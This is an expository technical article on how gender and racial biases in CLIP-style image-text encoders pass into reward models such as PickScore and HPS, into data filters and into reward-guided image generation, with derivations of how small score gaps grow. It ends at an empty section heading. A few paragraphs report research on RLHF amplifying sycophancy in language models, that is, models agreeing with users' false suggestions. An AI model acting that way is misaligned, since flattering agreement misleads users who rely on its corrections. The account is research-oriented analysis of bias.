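# How Biases in Image-Text Encoders Pass Into Reward Models, AI Judges and Data Filters

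## What image-text encoders do and which systems are built on them

An image-text encoder is a neural network that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, in one shared space, so that a picture ends up close to the words that describe it. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021. The closeness of two embeddings can be measured as a single number, which serves as a score for how well a picture fits a text. Developers use these scores, and networks that contain the encoders, to choose training data for image generators, to grade the generators' pictures and to steer generators toward pictures that people like.

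CLIP was trained on pictures and captions from the web, and researchers have documented associations about gender and race in the model. Whether those associations reach a later system depends on how that system uses CLIP. Some systems use CLIP unchanged, some retrain it, and others often compared with them contain only one of its two encoders, or neither.

### Contrastive training

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both from scratch on 400 million picture-caption pairs. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and included up to 20,000 pairs per query.

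Training runs in batches. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the program compares every picture with every caption, which gives an $N \times N$ grid. The $N$ cells on the diagonal belong to true pairs and the other $N^2 - N$ to mismatches. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each grid contained more than a billion mismatches. The comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings: 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the cosines on the diagonal and lower the rest. With $s_{ij}$ for the cosine between picture $i$ and caption $j$, the quantity to minimise is

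$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand term is small when a picture lies closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The right-hand term does the same for a caption among the pictures. The temperature $\tau$, which training also adjusts, sets how strongly a small difference in cosine affects the loss. At the starting value of 0.07, a caption whose cosine similarity to the picture is 0.05 higher than another caption's gets about twice the weight. At 0.01, the lowest value Radford and colleagues allowed, it gets about 148 times the weight. Small differences in cosine are therefore a normal part of how CLIP tells things apart.

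Using any cue that helps pair pictures with captions lowers this loss. If captions about nurses mostly accompany pictures of women, a woman's appearance is such a cue, and the loss has no term that treats it differently from a uniform or a hospital ward.

Because the text encoder accepts free text, CLIP needs no fixed list of categories. A user who wants to sort pictures writes down some labels, embeds them, and assigns each picture to the closest one. A user who wants a grade takes the cosine for one picture and one text. The metric CLIPScore, from *CLIPScore* (2021), is almost exactly that:

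$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(\text{picture}, \text{text}),\, 0)$$

A cosine of 0.30 becomes a score of 0.75. The factor 2.5 only makes the numbers easier to read.

### Attribute bias and how to measure it

Attribute bias is a systematic difference in score or association that follows a perceived attribute, such as gender, when that attribute is irrelevant to the task. For example, a scorer has an attribute bias if it consistently gives the caption "a photo of a doctor" a higher score when paired with an image of a man in a white coat than with an otherwise identical image of a woman.

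OpenAI's own staff reported early examples in *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021). They had CLIP label 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a collection of faces with race, gender and age labels. The available labels included "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person", as well as four non-human ones such as "animal" and "gorilla". CLIP assigned a non-human label to 14.4% of the Black faces and to at most 7.6% of any other group. It assigned a crime label to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women. The racial pattern was different for crime labels, which CLIP assigned to 24.9% of White, 16.4% of Black and 1.3% of East Asian faces.

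The choice of labels strongly affected the results. When Agarwal and colleagues added the label "child", the share of 10-to-19-year-olds given a crime or non-human label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. The threshold for accepting a label also mattered. For pictures of members of the US Congress, the top occupation labels were words like "lawmaker" for both genders, but lower-ranked labels included "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A bias measurement on CLIP therefore depends on the set of texts used as well as on the encoder.

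The embedding association test tries to make such measurements comparable. Researchers first built it for word embeddings, on the model of psychology's Implicit Association Test, and later extended it to pictures. It needs four sets of embeddings: two groups to compare, $X$ and $Y$, and two sets of opposed attributes, $A$ and $B$, usually pleasant and unpleasant things. For each item $w$ from either group, the test computes how much closer $w$ lies to $A$ than to $B$:

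$$s(w, A, B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w, a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w, b)$$

The effect size is the difference between the group averages, divided by the standard deviation of $s$ over all items:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x, A, B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y, A, B)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w, A, B)}$$

Here is a made-up case with two pictures per group and one word on each side.

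| Picture | Cosine with "joy" | Cosine with "agony" | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower 1 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Flower 2 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Insect 1 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Insect 2 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

The flowers average 0.05 and the insects 0.02, a gap of 0.03. The standard deviation of the four values is about 0.021, so $d \approx 1.44$, which is very large by the usual conventions. If every $s$ were ten times smaller, $d$ would be the same. A large effect size therefore means that the groups separate cleanly, but it doesn't measure how many points separate them in a score such as CLIPScore.

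Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, ran 26 such tests on each of 131 CLIP models, with pictures and texts in every combination of roles. In about 79% of the 3,406 results, the association pointed the same way as in people. That figure includes associations that are not obviously harmful. Two of the comparisons were flowers against insects and musical instruments against weapons. For gender, the expected direction was women as *more* pleasant than men, since earlier research had found that association.

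### Which systems contain which encoder

CLIPScore uses the encoder unchanged. The original version used OpenAI's ViT-B/32, a small CLIP model whose name gives the type and size of its image network. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) computes CLIPScore with a larger CLIP model, so scores reported under that name can come from different encoders.

The LAION aesthetic predictor, from the group behind the LAION web datasets, also keeps CLIP frozen and adds a small trained part on top. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a linear estimator, which multiplies each coordinate of the picture's embedding by a weight and adds up the results. It does not use the prompt. According to the survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025), the second version stacks five layers on the frozen encoder. The survey names the ViT-L/14 of OpenCLIP, an open-source project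 that trains CLIP-style models, as the base, while *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) cites OpenAI's. Either way, the score can reflect only the information about a picture that the encoder put into the embedding.

PickScore is a reward model, a network that gives a picture and its prompt one number meant to reflect what people prefer. Kirstain and colleagues built it by fine-tuning a CLIP ViT-H/14 on 583,747 examples in which users of a web app had compared two generated pictures. It keeps CLIP's architecture, and its score is still the product of a text embedding and a picture embedding. For scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, the model's probability that a user picks the first picture is $e^{s_1}/(e^{s_1}+e^{s_2})$, and training moves that probability toward the recorded choice. Training took 4,000 steps and less than an hour on eight GPUs.

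The Human Preference Score (HPS) has been built on more than one CLIP encoder, so a study that writes only "HPS" leaves unclear which encoder it is about. *Human Preference Score* (2023) started from CLIP ViT-L/14 and retrained only the last ten layers of the image encoder and the last six of the text encoder. For the second version, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) collected about 798,000 comparisons in *HPS v2*. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) lists that version's base as CLIP ViT-H/14. Version 2.1 followed in 2024, and the project's announcement mentions "higher quality datasets" but no new base. Wu and colleagues warn against comparing scores between 2.0 and 2.1. From 2.0 to 2.1, the average score falls from 26.95 to 25.35 for the generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 and rises from 27.80 to 31.34 for SDXL Refiner.

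PickScore and HPSv2 are built on a ViT-H/14 from OpenCLIP, which trained it on the dataset LAION-2B. OpenAI's largest vision transformer in the original CLIP paper was the smaller ViT-L/14, so the size of the base model is enough to tell them apart. The two models share no weights, but they are linked through the training data. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) notes that the makers of LAION-2B used OpenAI's CLIP to filter its two billion pairs, and *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) also notes LAION's dependence on the original model. To measure what preference training changed in PickScore, researchers have to compare it with OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14, because a comparison with OpenAI's CLIP would also include differences between the two encoders.

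*Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS), which keeps more of CLIP's output and no longer uses a cosine as the final score. MPS takes CLIP's features for every patch of the image and every word of the prompt and merges them in a cross-attention layer, which relates each patch to the words most relevant to it. A mask restricts the words to those relevant to the chosen criterion, such as aesthetics or detail.

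Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built ImageReward on BLIP, another image-text model, after trying both BLIP and CLIP. With the same training data, the BLIP version predicted 65.1% of human preferences and the CLIP version 63.0%. (Lin and colleagues list the base as BLIPv2, but *ImageReward* lists it as BLIP.) BLIP's method is related to CLIP's, and *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) puts the two in one class because both have contrastive pretraining. But if CLIP and ImageReward share a bias, ImageReward cannot have inherited it through CLIP's weights.

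VQAScore is partly built on CLIP. Lin and colleagues turn the prompt into a question, "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no", and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. For their own model, they join CLIP's image encoder to the language model FlanT5 and train the combination on 665,000 examples of questions about pictures. The model doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, so an association between a word and a kind of face could come from the language model or the question data as easily as from CLIP.

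Unlike the earlier HPS versions, *HPSv3* (2025) is built on a general vision-language model, which is then trained on 1.17 million comparisons. It could be connected to CLIP only through that model's image encoder.

| System | Starting point | Further training | Main uses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32, unchanged | None | Evaluating | *CLIPScore* |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP ViT-L/14, frozen, plus a small head | Regression on aesthetic ratings | Filtering, evaluating | Abdel Magid and colleagues |
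| PickScore | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, fine-tuned | 583,747 choices by app users | Evaluating, selecting, optimising | Kirstain and colleagues |
| HPSv2.0 | CLIP ViT-H/14, fine-tuned | 645,000 comparisons (training part) | Evaluating, optimising | Wu and colleagues |
| HPSv2.1 | No new base announced | "Higher quality datasets" | Evaluating, optimising | Wu and colleagues |
| MPS | CLIP features plus cross-attention | 898,315 comparisons (training part), four criteria | Evaluating | Zhang and colleagues |
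| ImageReward | BLIP | 136,892 comparisons (8,878 prompts, test part included) | Evaluating, selecting, optimising | Xu and colleagues |
| VQAScore | CLIP image encoder plus FlanT5 | 665,000 question-answer examples | Evaluating | Lin and colleagues |
| HPSv3 | General vision-language model | 1.17 million comparisons | Evaluating, refining pictures | *HPSv3* |

Fine-tuning substantially changes how CLIP ranks images. On the newest test set in *HPSv3*, plain CLIP ViT-H/14 agrees with human choices 48.6% of the time, slightly below chance. PickScore and HPSv2, which are fine-tuned models with the same architecture, agree about 65% of the time, so they must rank many pairs in the opposite order from plain CLIP. Fine-tuning may also have changed some of CLIP's biases.

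### Four uses

Developers filter data before they train a generator. They score many web images and keep only those above a cut-off. Evaluation comes last, when developers compare generators by their average scores. Xu and colleagues ranked six generators by hand and found that ImageReward gave the same order, while CLIP's scores had a correlation of only 0.60 with the hand ranking.

Selecting means producing many pictures for one prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues did this with 100 pictures per prompt, and people preferred PickScore's choice to plain CLIP's in 71.3% of cases. Optimising uses the score as a training signal. Xu and colleagues use the gradient of the reward to update the generator's weights, while Abdel Magid and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the random noise from which the picture starts. These methods have become routine,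 and *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports that most open-weight generators on the public leaderboard LMArena have gone through some form of preference training.

### Inheritance, transfer and amplification

"The reward model gets its bias from CLIP" can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

Inheritance means that a bias in an encoder is also present in a system built on it. To show inheritance, a researcher measures the same association in the system and in the actual encoder it was built on, ideally with the same pictures and prompts. Finding the bias in both doesn't prove that the encoder caused it. A reward model built on a neutral encoder might still show the bias if the people who supplied the preference data had it.

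Bias transfers from an encoder to the systems built on it if changing the encoder's bias changes theirs, or at least if more biased encoders yield more biased systems. Testing this requires varying the encoder while keeping everything else fixed. One could train the same head on the same ratings on top of each of ten encoders, or remove gender information from one encoder and rerun every later step. A correlation across ready-made models is weaker evidence because those models also differ in size and training data.

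Amplification means that the bias is larger after a step than before it, on the same measure. Raw scores rarely allow this comparison, as the two versions of HPSv2 show. Abdel Magid and colleagues therefore rescale each model's scores to the same mean and spread. This is sensible, but the standardised bias can then change even when the gap between two groups stays the same. For example, a gap of 0.02 counts as 0.2 if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, and as 0.4 if the standard deviation is 0.05. The embedding association test has the same problem because it also divides by a standard deviation.

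A reward model can also have a bias that its encoder lacks. Mannering and colleagues look for such biases by using CLIP and the LAION aesthetic predictor as controls without preference training. The aesthetic predictor is an imperfect control because its head was trained on people's ratings of how good pictures look.

### Perceived labels and the choice of yardstick

Race and gender in these studies are perceived labels, assigned from appearance because a generated person has no identity to report. Abdel Magid and colleagues use photographs from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects stated their own race and gender. They average the CLIP embeddings of the photographs in each of eight groups, then give each generated picture the label of the nearest average. They acknowledge that this measures resemblance and simplifies identity. The method also uses a CLIP encoder to study CLIP and its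 relatives, and that encoder's errors may differ from group to group.

The measured size of a bias also depends on the standard of comparison researchers choose. Abdel Magid and colleagues take neutrality as the ideal, so race and gender should not affect the score when the prompt leaves them open. Other researchers choose equal representation for reasons of fairness, with as many women as men among the generated doctors. If the standard were instead that pictures match the workforce, a model that favours women for "nurse" and men for "firefighter" might meet it.

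## Theory: how a small score gap is passed on and enlarged

An encoder's bias reaches later systems as a difference between scores. For example, pictures of men might score slightly higher than pictures of women for the same prompt. Once someone has measured this difference, a few lines of algebra predict its effect on a filter, a reward model or an optimiser.

### The gap for a single prompt

CLIP scales its embeddings to length 1, so the cosine between a text embedding $t$ and a picture embedding $v$ is the dot product $t \cdot v$. Averaging the scores of many pictures gives the same result as scoring their average embedding. For two groups of pictures, $A$ and $B$, with mean embeddings $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the gap in average score is therefore

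$$g(t) = t \cdot \mu_A - t \cdot \mu_B = t \cdot (\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

The vector $\mu_A - \mu_B$ depends only on the pictures, and $t$ depends only on the prompt. An encoder can separate men from women perfectly and still produce no score gap for a prompt whose embedding is orthogonal to that vector. With another prompt, the same pictures can have a gap in either direction.

Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, measured an example. They collected photographs of male and female doctors and nurses from Google Images and scored all of them with CLIP against both job titles. The men averaged 0.020 higher for "doctor" and 0.061 lower for "nurse". The pictures were the same both times, so only $t$ had changed. (The paper calls these numbers cosine similarities, but the averages lie around 0.8, which looks more like the CLIPScore scale, where a cosine of 0.32 becomes 0.80. If so, the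 gaps in cosine are about 0.008 and 0.024.)

The difference vector contains everything that differs between the two groups on average, not just gender. If the women in the photographs wear scrubs more often than the men, some of the "nurse" gap comes from the scrubs.

### What further training can do to the gap

A linear head, like the one in the first LAION aesthetic predictor, replaces the text embedding $t$ with a learned list of weights $w$, so the gap becomes $w \cdot (\mu_A - \mu_B)$. The new gap can be larger or smaller than the old one, zero, or reversed, depending on the angle between $w$ and $\mu_A - \mu_B$. If two groups have the same mean embedding, a linear head cannot produce a gap between them, but a head with several layers can if the groups differ in spread or shape.

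Preference training usually follows the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater picks picture $x$ over picture $y$ depends on the difference between their rewards $r$:

$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}$$

This is PickScore's training rule in another form. Solving for the rewards gives

$$r(x) - r(y) = \log\frac{P(x \text{ beats } y)}{1 - P(x \text{ beats } y)}$$

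With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training moves every reward difference to the log-odds of the raters' choices. Take two pictures that differ only in perceived gender, and an encoder that starts with a gap of 0.20 in favour of the man. (At a temperature of 0.01, a cosine gap of 0.002 is enough for that.) The result depends on how often raters choose the man's picture:

| Raters choose the man's picture | Gap after training | Effect on the starting gap of 0.20 |
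|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0.49 | Enlarged |
| 55% | 0.20 | Kept |
| 52% | 0.08 | Shrunk |
| 50% | 0 | Removed |
| 45% | −0.20 | Reversed |

The starting gap doesn't affect the middle column. In this ideal case, a reward model gets all of its bias from its raters and none from its encoder. Random errors by individual raters don't change that. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that independent deviations with a mean of zero shrink as the data accumulate, while a systematic shift can persist into the reward.

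So the encoder's own bias can survive only because real training falls short of the ideal. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain et al., 2022) uses a linear classifier to show one way this happens. Each training step adds a multiple of a training example to the weights. If the new data have no component along some direction, training never changes the weights in that direction, and whatever the model learned there earlier stays. For a linear reward model trained under Bradley-Terry, each step adds a multiple of the *difference* between the chosen and rejected embeddings. A pair in which both pictures show women therefore does little to change how the model scores women relative to men.

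*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) makes the same point about language models that agree too readily with users: only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a reward gap between the two. In image data, this suggests that an encoder's association is hardest to correct where generators are most stereotyped. If a generator draws almost only women for "nurse", its users rarely get to choose between a male and a female nurse.

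A majority preference doesn't determine the direction of the gap either. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if Bradley-Terry describes the raters correctly, the average gap has the same sign as the average log-odds over mixed pairs. Suppose pictures from group $A$ win 60% of the time against nine tenths of group $B$'s pictures, and 1% of the time against the remaining tenth, which are outstanding. Group $A$ wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, so the mean reward is higher for $B$.

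How much bias carries over also depends on how much of the network is retrained. Salman and colleagues planted an artificial bias by adding a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and then adapted the resulting classifier to other tasks. The classifier stayed sensitive to the square, more so when they retrained only the last layer than when they retrained everything. Spreading the square evenly over the new training data to break the association removed the bias under full retraining but not under last-layer retraining. By analogy, balanced ratings should be less effective at removing bias from a head on a frozen CLIP than from a fully fine-tuned model like PickScore. The analogy may not hold, however, because gender is a far more complex cue than a yellow square.

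Full retraining doesn't always remove the influence of a model's starting weights, though. *Features are fate* (2024) shows this for deep linear networks, which stack several layers of weights with nothing nonlinear between them. Fine-tuning can remove that influence, but when the data don't determine all the weights, many solutions fit equally well, and the starting weights influence which one training reaches. Reward models have hundreds of millions of weights, so they seem closer to the second case.

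### Cutting off at a threshold

A data filter keeps whatever scores above a cut-off. Suppose it scores two groups of equal size, both with normally distributed scores and the same spread, but one group's mean is 0.2 standard deviations higher. The two distributions overlap almost completely, so someone guessing the group from the score would be right 54% of the time.

| Kept overall | Kept from the favoured group | Kept from the other group | Favoured group's share of places |
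|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 54% |
| 30% | 33.5% | 26.5% | 56% |
| 10% | 11.7% | 8.3% | 59% |
| 1% | 1.26% | 0.74% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.13% | 0.07% | 66% |

Stricter filters favour the group more because the ratio between the two curves grows as the score rises. At a score $z$ standard deviations above the midpoint, the favoured group is $e^{0.2z}$ times as common as the other. Choosing the best of several pictures has a similar effect. The top scorer out of 100 random pictures from this mixture comes from the favoured group about 62% of the time.

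The assumption of equal spread matters most, because a strict filter's effect depends on the spread of each group's scores as well as the difference in means. If the disfavoured group's standard deviation is 1.2 instead of 1, the favoured group still makes up about 52% of the top 30% of pictures. But it makes up only about 34% of the top 1%, because the group with the wider spread has more pictures at both extremes.

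The example also assumes a single gap, but filters for picture-caption pairs score each picture against its own caption, so the gap varies with the caption. Suppose the gap is 0.2 standard deviations in favour of men for "doctor" and the same size in favour of women for "nurse", and the data contains equal numbers of male doctors, female doctors, male nurses and female nurses. A filter that keeps the top 30% then leaves as many men as women overall, so an audit that only counts men and women would miss the bias. But 56% of the remaining doctors are men, and 56% of the remaining nurses are women.

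### Optimising under a penalty

Reward-guided fine-tuning can move the shares much further than a filter. Developers who train a generator for a higher reward commonly add a penalty for moving away from the base model. Let $p(x)$ be the base model's probability of producing picture $x$ for some prompt, and $q(x)$ the tuned model's. The goal is to maximise

$$\sum_x q(x)\, r(x) - b \sum_x q(x) \log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

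The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. The number $b$ sets how much that separation costs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short derivation of the solution. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, differentiate with respect to $q(x)$, and set the result to zero:

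$$r(x) - b\left(\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{r(x)/b}$$

Summing over the pictures in each group gives the effect on the odds of $A$ against $B$:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{mean}_A\, e^{r/b}}{\text{mean}_B\, e^{r/b}}$$

If the rewards of the two groups have the same distribution except for a constant gap $g$, the fraction is $e^{g/b}$. With $g = 0.5$ and $b = 0.25$, it is $e^2$, or about 7.4. A generator that drew the favoured group 50% of the time would then draw it 88% of the time. A share of 80% would become 97%, and 20% would become 65%.

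Under Bradley-Terry, a gap of 0.5 means that raters pick the favoured group's picture 62% of the time. With $b = 1$, a generator that starts out balanced would also end up showing the favoured group 62% of the time. Any smaller $b$ exaggerates the raters' preference, and at $b = 0.25$ the share is 88%. If the developers then repeat the process with the tuned generator as the new base, the odds rise by another factor of $e^2$ and the share reaches 98%. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) analyses a related loop, in which generators learn from earlier outputs that people have selected. In that loop, the expected reward rises from round to round and its variance collapses.

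The effect of a 0.5 score gap on the shares depends on the penalty $b$. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing the penalty by that constant. Two reward models can therefore rank all pictures in the same order and still produce different shares at the same $b$.

The constant gap is a strong assumption. Shapira and colleagues show that, in general, a trait's share rises exactly when pictures with the trait have a higher mean $e^{r/b}$ than pictures without it. Under weak optimisation, this reduces to comparing mean rewards, but as $b$ shrinks, rare pictures with very high rewards dominate. For example, suppose rewards are normally distributed in both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the favoured group and 0.6 in the other. With the same $g$ and $b$ as before, the favoured group's share falls from 50% to 46%.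 The change also scales with $p_A(1-p_A)$, where $p_A$ is the base model's share of group $A$, so optimisation changes the shares little when the generator almost never draws one of the groups.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the predicted direction holds in language models. For each of many questions in which the user suggested something false, reward models scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several new answers then increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

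The formula describes a perfect optimiser, and image generators may not come close to one. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for diffusion and flow models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. The condition is that the noise added during fine-tuning follows a "memoryless" schedule, which removes a distortion caused by the starting noise. The method comes from *Adjoint Matching* (2024). Other procedures may stop early or use no KL penalty, and then there is no $b$ to put into the formula. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows another way language models can fail. If the network cannot represent the ideal solution, a small penalty pushes it to concentrate on a few outputs. An image generator that collapsed like this could end up near 100% for either group, depending on which pictures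 it produced.

### Guarantees from fair representations

These calculations start from a known gap. A separate line of theory asks what anyone can guarantee about later decisions from the embedding alone. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, consider yes-or-no decisions by someone who sees only a processed version of the data, which could be an embedding. Let the balanced error be the average of the error rates on the two groups when somebody guesses group membership from the embedding. They prove that, for every possible decision rule,

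$$|P(\text{yes} \mid A) - P(\text{yes} \mid B)| \le 1 - 2 \times (\text{lowest possible balanced error})$$

If nobody can guess the group from the score better than by tossing a coin, the error rate is 0.5 and the difference between groups must be zero. In the filter example, the best guess from the score is wrong 46% of the time, so acceptance rates can differ by at most 8 percentage points. The filter that keeps half the pictures reaches that limit.

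The bound limits the difference between the groups' acceptance rates, not their ratio. When the filter keeps only 1%, the rates are half a percentage point apart, well within the limit, yet the favoured group's rate is 1.7 times the other's. McNamara and colleagues prove a separate bound for ratios, which depends on how confidently the group can be inferred from the most revealing value of the embedding. With two normal curves, that confidence approaches 100% far out in the tail, so this second bound no longer limits the ratio.

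*Fair Representation* (Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli, 2021) extends the guarantees to seven definitions of fairness, including equal acceptance rates among qualified people. It compares distributions of embeddings by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A representation is $\alpha$-fair if the two groups' embeddings are at most $\alpha$ apart, and $\beta$-discriminative for a task if the embeddings of positive and negative cases are at least $1-\beta$ apart. If both conditions hold, unfairness under each of the seven definitions stays below a constant times the larger of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

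The condition on $\beta$ is necessary because a representation can hide group membership and still let its users treat qualified people differently by group. For example, a representation could record one bit, which is 1 for qualified people in group $A$ and unqualified people in group $B$, and 0 for everyone else. If half of each group is qualified, the bit reveals nothing about group membership. But a user who accepts everyone with a 1 accepts all the qualified people in $A$ and no qualified people in $B$. Shen and colleagues also show that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can both be zero only when the groups have equal shares of qualified people.

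These theorems are of limited use for CLIP. They show that a fair representation leads to fair decisions, but not that a biased one leads to biased decisions. Abdel Magid and colleagues could sort generated faces by their closeness to average CLIP embeddings, which suggests that perceived gender is easy to predict from CLIP embeddings. If so, $\alpha$ is close to 1, and the bound allows almost any amount of bias, including none. The guarantees also apply only to a fixed representation, so they don't cover a model whose developers fine-tune the encoder itself.

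### Biased text embeddings and balanced generators

Kuchlous and colleagues try to prove that a biased encoder leads to a biased system. The first half of *Bias Begets Bias* covers diffusion models that take a text embedding as input. They call the embedding of a prompt such as "nurse" $\varepsilon$-close to "woman" if the distance between the embeddings of "nurse" and "woman nurse" is at most $\varepsilon$. They call a generator balanced if, for every attribute $i$, the distributions of pictures for "nurse" and for "nurse" with that attribute are at most $1-v_i$ apart in total variation. Roughly, $v_i$ is the minimum share of pictures that must have the attribute.

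The theorem assumes that a change in the text embedding changes the denoising network's output by at most $L$ times as much. It also assumes that the distributions of pictures of "man nurse" and "woman nurse" hardly overlap, with a total variation distance of at least $1-\varepsilon$ for an $\varepsilon$ below half the smallest $v_i$. If the embedding of "nurse" lies within $\varepsilon/(\sqrt{T}L)$ of the embedding of "woman nurse", where $T$ is the length of the denoising process, the generator cannot be balanced.

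Because the embeddings of "nurse" and "woman nurse" are nearly equal, the outputs are nearly equal at every denoising step, and the differences add up to a KL divergence of at most $T(L \times \text{distance})^2$. By a standard inequality, the total variation distance between the pictures for the two prompts is then at most $\varepsilon$. Since the pictures for "man nurse" barely overlap with those for "woman nurse", they are at least $1-2\varepsilon$ away from those for "nurse", which is too far for the "nurse" pictures to be balanced between men and women.

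The argument is valid, but real embeddings may never meet its condition, which Kuchlous and colleagues call "extremely strong". If balance means at least 40% of each gender, $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.2. In their table of CLIP text embeddings for 12 occupations, the closest pair is "biologist" and "male biologist", with a cosine of 0.978. That is a distance of 0.21, which is too large even if $T$ and $L$ are both 1, and higher values make the requirement stricter. The abstract describes an unbiased text embedding as a necessary condition for a balanced generator. But the theorem rules out balance only for a prompt that almost coincides with one of its gendered versions, not for one that is merely closer to "woman" than to "man".

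The experiment by Kuchlous and colleagues fits the broader claim better. They trained a small diffusion model from scratch on 36,000 synthetic pictures of nurses, philosophers and generic people, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. The text input came from word embeddings trained on news, not from CLIP. In these embeddings, "nurse" is closer to "woman" and "philosopher" is closer to "man". Women made up 59.6% of the generated nurses, 44.6% of the philosophers and 50.4% of the people. Discarding unclear pictures left 109 of 170 nurses and 130 of 170 philosophers. With samples that small, the nurse result is borderline significant and the philosopher result is compatible with an even split.

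The second half of the paper is about scoring and applies to the gap $g(t)$. Kuchlous and colleagues rescale the cosine to run from 0 to 1 and call a scorer multiaccurate if its average error on each group's pictures is at most $\alpha$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ of Shen and colleagues). If men's and women's pictures truly fit the prompt equally well, the cosine gap of a multiaccurate scorer is at most $4\alpha$, so a gap of $g$ means that the scorer's average error on at least one group's pictures is $g/4$ or more. This result assumes only that the pictures fit equally well, and nothing about how CLIP works.

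A further theorem is meant to detect the bias from text embeddings alone. It assumes that pictures of female doctors lie within $\varepsilon$ of the text "female doctor", and it limits the gap between the text similarities to $4\alpha + 2\varepsilon$. CLIP's pictures and texts are too far apart for this limit to be useful. Even if the paper's scores of about 0.8 are cosines, the distance between picture and text is about 0.6, so $2\varepsilon$ exceeds 1, while the largest text gap in the table is 0.052.

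Multiplying the measured gaps by a generator's gender shares shows how a biased scorer affects a ranking. A generator that draws only male doctors and only female nurses would average 0.817 over the two prompts, and a balanced one would average 0.796. Kuchlous and colleagues put the advantage over balanced generators at more than 5%, but their numbers give about 2.5%. The 5% is the advantage over a generator that draws only female doctors and only male nurses. They also propose scoring each picture against "male doctor" and "female doctor" and keeping the higher score, which made the result nearly independent of the gender mix in their test.

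### What theory leaves open

None of these results predicts the size of a gap, which depends on the encoder's training data, the prompt and the pictures.

Theory also leaves open whether a gap survives further training: it could persist in full, reverse, or end up anywhere in between. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, cite the fair-representation theorems as a reason to expect transfer, but they found no consistent pattern in the captioning and question-answering systems they built on different CLIP models. The models' representations had become more alike during the later training.

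Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found a more persistent bias in language reward models. They trained pairs of reward models on identical preference data, one starting from Meta's Llama and the other from Google's Gemma. The Llama versions ranked words about achievement higher, while the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. This difference narrowed early in training but remained after 77,000 comparisons. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even that was not enough with a third starting model, Qwen.

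PickScore's training set is almost six times as large, but the two are only loosely comparable because Christian and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and used text data. For gender, the relevant number is also smaller than PickScore's total, because it includes only the comparisons in which a user chose between a man and a woman for the same prompt.

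## Comparisons across encoders: do more biased ones give more biased systems?

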